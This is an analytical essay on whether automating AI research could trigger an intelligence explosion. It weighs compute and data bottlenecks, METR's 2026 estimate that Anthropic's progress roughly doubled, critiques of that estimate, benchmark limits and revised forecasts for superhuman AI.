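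Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and might learn to do it better. But Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Some techniques also work only on capable models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been wasted effort.

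Forethought replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ of 0, at which nothing could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because companies hired many more researchers over the same decade.

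A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and use each software gain to run the same model with less computing power. It could then run more experiments and more copies, but the copies would be no more capable. If Tadepalli is right that efficiency can't replace capability, this would help only until the company ran into tasks that its model couldn't do.

### Software gains that depend on scale

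Compute may limit the loop in another way, because some of what researchers record as software progress apparently comes from larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. At that rate, software would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between the releases of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

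One of Epoch AI's two explanations is better data. Developers have replaced much of the raw web text in their training sets with filtered text and with text that other models wrote to teach particular skills. They also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% as much training compute. The 3% figure understates the compute distillation requires, because it leaves out training the larger model.

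The other explanation is that a few innovations improve efficiency mainly at large scale. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 operations, the total gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the total could be far off, but the gain grew with scale in the range the researchers tested.

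If this is right, developers obtained much of their "software progress" by buying more chips to exploit ideas they already had. A software intelligence explosion could not do this, because by definition its supply of chips is fixed. In a 2026 article on data, Forethought concedes that if progress would be only half as fast with constant training compute, r would also halve, which could "very plausibly" block an explosion. Halving Forethought's median for r would give 0.6. But that median already includes a deduction for computers no longer getting larger, so halving it would count part of that effect twice.

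But r could be higher than many estimates, which assume software efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, r roughly doubles. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale, and Epoch AI notes that AI recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute. On balance, Epoch AI considers an explosion less likely than it did before examining the sources of progress, and it gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year. Forethought, which is more sympathetic to the idea of an explosion, gave a 10–40% chance of an improvement of that size without new hardware.

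### Training data beyond the human level

A shortage of suitable data could delay the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but few records show how a good researcher decides which experiments are worth running. Forethought thinks companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build practice exercises for most parts of the research process.

Once AI does the research, Forethought does not expect the amount of data to be a serious problem. Software progress largely consists of getting the same results from less compute and less data, and researchers can use one dataset for many experiments. Improving the quality of data is harder. Developers have so far done this largely by collecting what skilled people already know. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as examples.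 But people can't supply examples beyond the level of the best humans. To get past that level, AI would have to produce better examples than any in its training data, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

New methods bring another difficulty, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer well because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique that AI invents next year will have no such literature. AI might therefore match humans at using existing methods but then fall behind them at using the ones it invents. It could write the missing tutorials itself, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from machine-written text than from human text.

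Forethought argues that both problems would slow each step without preventing acceleration. For example, AI might otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data made each step 50% longer, the first would take six months and the second six weeks, which is still much shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

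This holds only if the handicap stays the same size. If examples become harder to check as AI moves further beyond human ability, the handicap will affect later steps more than earlier ones, much as a higher β would. One commenter on the article suggested that acceleration might be impossible until AI learns from about as few examples as humans do, because a researcher's judgement has to keep up with a changing field. Forethought expects AI to reach that point only late in the explosion.

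### Data for real-world jobs

AI could become superhuman at AI research and still lack much of the knowledge most jobs require. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones doing so. In that case, AI would surpass humans in research ability well before it did in total output.

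With present methods, the gap would be long. Language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime, and collecting examples on that scale for every occupation could take decades. Forethought replies that an intelligence explosion would produce new learning methods that need no more examples than a human does. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from.

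Forethought thinks a method developed on digital tasks would also work in a hospital or a factory, because methods of learning transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method produced expert networks for both games. Researchers could also test a new method on unfamiliar software and a few real jobs before relying on it.

Getting the data may be harder, because many firms' private records give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought gives the example of three firms that supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 a year each. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, and the third firm can claim $4 of that because nobody can make sandwiches without it. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less and would earn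 more by refusing to sell. The deal can therefore collapse even though it could make everyone richer.

Forethought expects most firms to share their data with AI companies eventually, partly because an AI company could promise to use each firm's data only for that firm, and partly because firms without AI would struggle to compete with rivals that had it. It guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Public services and protected monopolies face less of this pressure, so we can infer little about them from this guess.

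### Training time

If each generation of AI required a full training run of three months or more, the feedback loop could repeat at most about four times a year, which is too slow for it to accelerate in the earlier example with an r of 1.2. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an automated company.

One way around the problem is to keep improving the same model after its main training run, which takes less time than a new run. Another is to shorten the run. Cutting a 12-week run to three weeks on the same chips leaves a quarter of the compute, so software has to become four times as efficient to produce an equally capable model. That would take about seven months if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and about 15 months if it grew threefold. If automation had already made software progress ten times as fast, the same gain would take three to seven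 weeks. Training time is therefore a greater obstacle at the start of an explosion than later on.

If the best innovations help most in large training runs, though, a company that shrinks its runs to speed up the feedback loop gives up some of the gains from scale. It may therefore have to choose between frequent small improvements and rare large ones. Adding researchers can't eliminate all the waiting either, because some problems have to be solved in sequence.

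### Research tasks that resist automation

Automation may also stall on the parts of research that AI can't do. In Tadepalli's model, those parts limit output no matter how efficient AI becomes at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

A spurt can end because AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total by 50%, so nearly all the benefit comes early. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already close to its limit. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, the best possible rewrite can at most double its speed.

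Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making a finished model run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to automate because a convincing test can take so much compute. The tasks that resist automation may therefore be the ones that use the most experiment compute. If so, the two bottlenecks, hard-to-automate tasks and limited compute, would reinforce each other.

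Forethought replies that research can speed up considerably before AI can do every task. It considers a company that would progress as fast with only its AI as with only its human researchers. Because the two have different strengths, together they might do ten times as much work as the humans alone. If labour and compute are weighted equally, software progress would be about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast. People would keep doing the tasks for which AI has little training data. Without people, AI would have to compensate with constant checking and testing, which Forethought expects would slow research greatly.

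Twice the pace is well short of an explosion, so the outcome depends on how quickly AI automates the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but that analysis assumes AI can improve hardware as well as software. They add that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

### How fast the chip supply is growing

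If software can't sustain the loop alone, the loop's speed depends on how quickly companies can add chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Josh You's October 2026 analysis, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

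The total stock of AI computing power has grown faster, by Epoch AI's count about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

Jason Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. New chips are therefore adding potential AI researchers faster than they add computing power for experiments, which makes a shortage of experiments more likely.

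A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply, but only for a time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. According to its *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is now growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. But a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI compute and grew fourfold a year, while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, would need all of it in just under five years.

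If experiments must grow in proportion to research labour, a thousandfold increase in research would need a thousand times the experiment compute. That would take about seven and a half years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, or five years if it grows fourfold. AI could still pull far ahead of humans, but over years instead of months.

Under a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of two-thirds on compute, a shortage of chips would slow research much less. If a company's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its research labour would have to grow about fivefold a year to match the growth in total research effort at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. New chips alone would nearly achieve this if they expanded the company's capacity to run AI at Li's rate of 4.6-fold a year, and better software would add more. Research effort could then grow faster than it did in those years if companies could keep buying chips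 at this rate and no government capped their compute.

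## How fast AI is improving now, and how much of it is due to AI

Over the past year Anthropic has probably improved its models about twice as fast as before, and AI has probably caused a good part of the acceleration. METR reached this conclusion in November 2026, after studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Its finding is the best evidence so far that the research feedback loop has begun to affect how fast AI improves. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it, and figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less consistent.

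### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work. AI companies do give it free use of their models. METR did not try Anthropic's unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's own scores for them.

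The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's capability from the same results, so it can compare models that took different tests. Its units are arbitrary, and a model with twice the score is not twice as capable, so progress is measured by how many points the best models gain in a year. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then.

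The 95% confidence interval around that figure is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks. That assumption matters a great deal because it stretches or shrinks the scale. If the hardest tests are further above the ordinary ones than METR assumed, a model that starts to pass them has gained more points. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

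METR's overall judgement of "around twice" is therefore based on more than the index. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what the AI should do and whether it has succeeded.

A lasting acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone are consistent with progress having jumped once, with Anthropic's large Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that much less likely, because they continue the steeper line. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the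 data well. Which of them produced METR's figure matters for extrapolating from it, because a jump adds to the total only once, while a steeper slope adds more every year.

METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are presumably misleading and 1.9 is closer to the truth.

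*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a third explanation. On Epoch AI's public index, the best models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. If AI assistance had doubled the pace again on top of reasoning training, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did before reasoning models, and they aren't. Each company's pace has doubled once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be the same improvement arriving a year later.

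This fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers fairly well. It also partly agrees with METR, which thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. The two differ on what has kept the pace up since then.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led people to try far more of them. Another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

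Readers can't easily judge between these accounts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors speed up their work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where a missing passage mattered. It also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. The 80% is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people who had no financial stake in the answer.

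Anthropic's private view was closer to METR's than its public statements suggested. In August the company announced that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just below a two-times speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the report's numbers that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

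The result surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had modelled the question in detail, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself had expected something like the larger figure, and thinks people who sharply changed their minds had been giving too little weight to what the companies were already telling them.

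### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a researcher at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

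Cotra starts from effective compute. If training compute and software efficiency normally contribute equally to its growth, and that growth doubles in speed while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast to supply the whole increase. If software normally contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

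The second step converts the software speedup into a labour speedup. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra gives these equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas formula, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour. For software to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must therefore work four to nine times as fast.

Her last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that triples its pace of software progress for eight months uses up two years' worth of ideas, while its staff and chips grow by only eight months' worth. AI has to make up the difference, and provide more help every month just to keep the pace constant. Cotra concludes that the labour uplift is now perhaps around 10, though it could be substantially more or less. She stresses that this means researchers doing *everything* ten times as fast, which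 would achieve much more than having ten times as many researchers.

The last step is the least certain. Suppose steady progress used to require total research effort to double every year. After eight months of software improving twice as fast, which is near the bottom of Cotra's range, the necessary labour uplift would be about 10, which agrees with her figure. After eight months at three times the old pace, the top of her range, it would be about 57. That is implausible unless ideas get harder to find more slowly than in this example or something other than AI has also sped up.

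Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. The staff polled on Slack may also have been thinking of the jobs where AI helps most, or counting work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

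Code output gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies a labour uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half got no faster, the same Cobb–Douglas formula gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. That is well below Cotra's 10, though it leaves out any help AI gives with the rest of the job. The estimate would also be lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same thing, or if people now ask for many programs that add little.

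### How much research compute contributed

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. Researchers who can suddenly test many more ideas have much more use for chips, so a sensible company would give them more. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for research.

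Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company also multiplies their research compute by K, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarises the argument, splits METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, and leaves the remaining 20% with other causes.

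Under the same assumption, Cotra's reasoning requires much less labour uplift. The table gives the uplift needed to start a given acceleration, before ideas get harder to find. The figures hold if software normally contributes half of AI progress and labour and experiment compute have equal weight.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of software progress | Labour uplift if experiment compute stays on trend | Labour uplift if experiment compute rises equally |
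|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 5 times |

The range METR considers unsurprising, 1.3 to 3, is therefore consistent with a labour uplift anywhere from below 2 to 25. In the last column, an uplift of 3 is enough to double the overall pace, and it is also close to what the code figures imply.

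Tadepalli's weakest assumption, which he acknowledges, is that extra compute always costs the same. In practice, Anthropic has to buy more chips or divert them from training and paying customers, and both may get more expensive as it takes more. But AI's share would reach METR's figure of 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Anthropic might also have been unable to move its compute quickly enough, but for the 80% to hold, it would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading company gave so little attention to its scarcest resource. The 80% would also hold if labour had a much heavier weight, 90% to compute's 10%, but that is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute.

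All of this is an argument about what Anthropic should have done, and the company could publish the data showing what it did. It has begun to publish how it divides its compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A series of these figures covering 2025 and 2026 could show whether research compute has grown faster than before, which one snapshot can't.

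METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had little reason to give its researchers the extra chips, so it is fair to count the whole 80% as a consequence of AI. But with the same assistance and no extra chips, the company would have lost the part of the acceleration that came from compute. The lower figure is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, which has to run on a fixed supply of chips. According to Barlark's summary, METR foresaw no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli accepts this, reasoning that Anthropic can keep increasing the supply.

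### Measurements of automation and speed at the leading companies

Anthropic's other figures suggest that AI does a large part of the research there but does not yet lead most of it. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the company's data that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model scored 62.8% in the August risk report on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. That score doesn't mean the company could do without 62.8% of its staff. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and its successor Mythos 5 only 50.3%, so scores don't rise with every model.

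Developers also measure progress by a model's *loss*, which is lower the better the model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, gives the loss of the company's successive base models on OpenAI's own code. From these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

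The figure of seven can't be compared with METR's 1.9 for Anthropic, because loss and the capability index measure different things. But the loss data are relevant to nostalgebraist's explanation. Reasoning training happens after a base model has learned to predict text, so its late arrival can't explain why base models suddenly got better at predicting text. Something else has sped up at OpenAI, but the loss data don't show what. Better data, more compute or a single good idea could each have contributed, with or without AI's help.

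According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and when its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, Google DeepMind credited more compute and organisational investment. Anthropic has also handed most of its programming to AI but reports much faster progress, which makes it harder to treat AI-written code as a measure of research progress.

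In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance might be keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, which would make it a major cause of the gains without producing an acceleration. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks, but an interview is much weaker evidence of that than a new measurement would be.

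### Task lengths on benchmarks and at work

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and tested AI on the same ones. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon of the best models METR tested was around 110 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

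Progress has since been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about METR's 2026 revision of the test, puts the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Here too the rate of progress has roughly doubled, but the change began in 2024, when AI could do little research by itself. The article attributes the change to reinforcement learning, which was taking up a rapidly growing share of developers' compute, and predicts that growth will slow again once that share can't rise much further. So a doubled rate of progress can be temporary, and can have a cause other than AI doing research.

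Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that such trends describe real work at all. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI, looking at tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He estimates each model's time horizon on METR's test from its score on Epoch AI's index, and gets figures 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that AI could reliably do jobs that take a person 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

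A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and a 133-fold gap is about seven. If time horizons on benchmarks and on real work both double every three and a half months, AI on real work is only a year and a half to two years behind AI on benchmarks. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would imply. If that continues, AI may not be able to take over the research until many years after the benchmarks suggest, but four months at one company is a short record for such a conclusion.

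Naam also discusses three objections from critics. One is that he converts scores on one index into time horizons on another test, so errors in the conversion could inflate the gap. Another is that some real tasks are impossible, which makes an 80% success rate much harder to reach. If nobody could have done 15% of the tasks that staff set, AI would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The third is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has released much less detail than OpenAI, so his figures can be right about OpenAI and Google while METR is right about Anthropic.

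Even so, he has a strong argument about what benchmarks leave out. A test that a computer can mark needs a clear goal and criterion for success, so test designers tend to choose tidy problems. Researchers spend much of their day on messier ones, such as deciding whether a disappointing result reflects a bad idea or a bad experiment. Even in programming, passing a test is not always enough. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

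Benchmarks are still useful for detecting changes in the pace of AI progress. If AI always does half as well on messy work as on tests, the tests overstate its ability but give the right rate of improvement. The measured rate is wrong only if that ratio changes, for instance because developers increasingly train on problems that resemble the tests. Naam's data are some evidence that this has happened at OpenAI. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, but progress in the judgement that research also needs may have sped up much less, or not at all.

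One way around the problem is to measure discoveries instead of test scores, since a developer can't train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs that language models had changed the discovery rate. These records measure finished results, so they avoid the difficulty with staff polls and code counts. But they come from fields where answers are unusually easy to check, and discoveries could speed up there while progress remains slow on work that has no agreed answer.

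In 2026, MIT researchers studied a broader sample of thousands of work tasks and found that AI performance rose smoothly across them. This counts against the idea that AI suddenly masters one kind of job after another, and a smooth rise gives workers and employers some warning. The finding is weaker evidence against an approaching intelligence explosion. An average over thousands of tasks will look smooth even if AI improves abruptly at a few of them, and the feedback loop needs rapid progress only in the tasks that make up AI research. Progress that accelerates slowly also looks much like steady progress in its early years.

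## Forecasts for the first years after AI research is automated

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought forward their dates for superhuman AI, citing METR's assessment of Anthropic. Each forecast combines a guess about how soon AI will automate AI research with a guess about how quickly it will then surpass human experts at everything else. Most of the forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If a forecaster gives superintelligence a 50% chance by some date on that assumption, but also sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it by then, the overall chance is 37.5%.

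### The AI Futures Model before METR's assessment

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, whose model simulates how AI takes over coding and research and how this speeds up further progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used the model to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is an easier milestone than SAR, which also requires good judgement about research.

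They estimated the date in three ways: from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from the labour uplift that AI gives programmers. They gave uplift the most weight. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed AI provides, doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that programmers at AI companies already worked twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

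Small changes to the inputs shift this date a lot. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the Automated Coder forward to November 2027. If programmers already worked four times as fast, as staff estimated in April, it would arrive in September 2027 even with a doubling time of five months.

In the full model, the three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs to all three himself, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. After adjusting the model's output by judgement, they published these dates for the Automated Coder:

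| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Lifland added time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model too confident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. For the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, Halstead set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulation runs, to allow for unknown delays. Halstead also set a maximum of two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the runs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

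### How METR's estimate led to 2027

METR's assessment came out less than three months later. METR's two main judgements were that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded from these that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. (On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) In the August model, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

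They now all expect SAR to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Before the update, Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change, but they also tried several other ways of estimating when SAR will arrive:

| Method | Date of SAR | Main weakness |
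|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 | Ignores further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Ignores further speed-up, but staff may exaggerate |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 | Ignores further speed-up |
| Extend the growth in how much each capability point speeds up software research | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI already helped a year ago |
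| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes software alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) | Relies on runs that the model considered unlikely |

*Research taste* is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting the results. Extrapolating its recent improvement gives a date in 2027, even if progress doesn't speed up. Automation has also risen steeply. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and more than 26% in August. But we can infer little from this trend about the last few per cent of the work, and judging by Tadepalli's model, those tasks could hold back all the rest.

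The filtered model gives an earlier date for two reasons. In the runs that match METR's estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, a higher starting level than the simple extrapolation usually assumes. The model also includes the feedback from automation, so progress keeps speeding up. When Lifland and colleagues kept only those matching runs in which AI also sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining runs.

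The TED-AI forecast depends heavily on whether SAR arrives in February or late 2027. If SAR arrives between July and December 2027, AI has at most six months before 2028 to go from automating AI research to outperforming experts in nearly every other field. A 65% chance of TED-AI by then would require either a very fast takeoff or SAR arriving as early as the filtered model predicts.

Filtering also assumes that METR's estimate is correct, although METR would not be surprised by a much smaller acceleration. Someone who trusted the August model would have given a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. If METR's report was ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, that person should now put the chance at 29%. Going much higher would require distrusting the original model, which would also make its remaining runs a doubtful guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked for the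 model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

### Doubts about superintelligence in 2027

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but rejects the inference that this will lead to TED-AI. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often agree that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that this will quickly produce AI that can do everything else, because other fields have less data and fewer clear tests of success. METR studied only AI research, so its findings don't resolve that disagreement.

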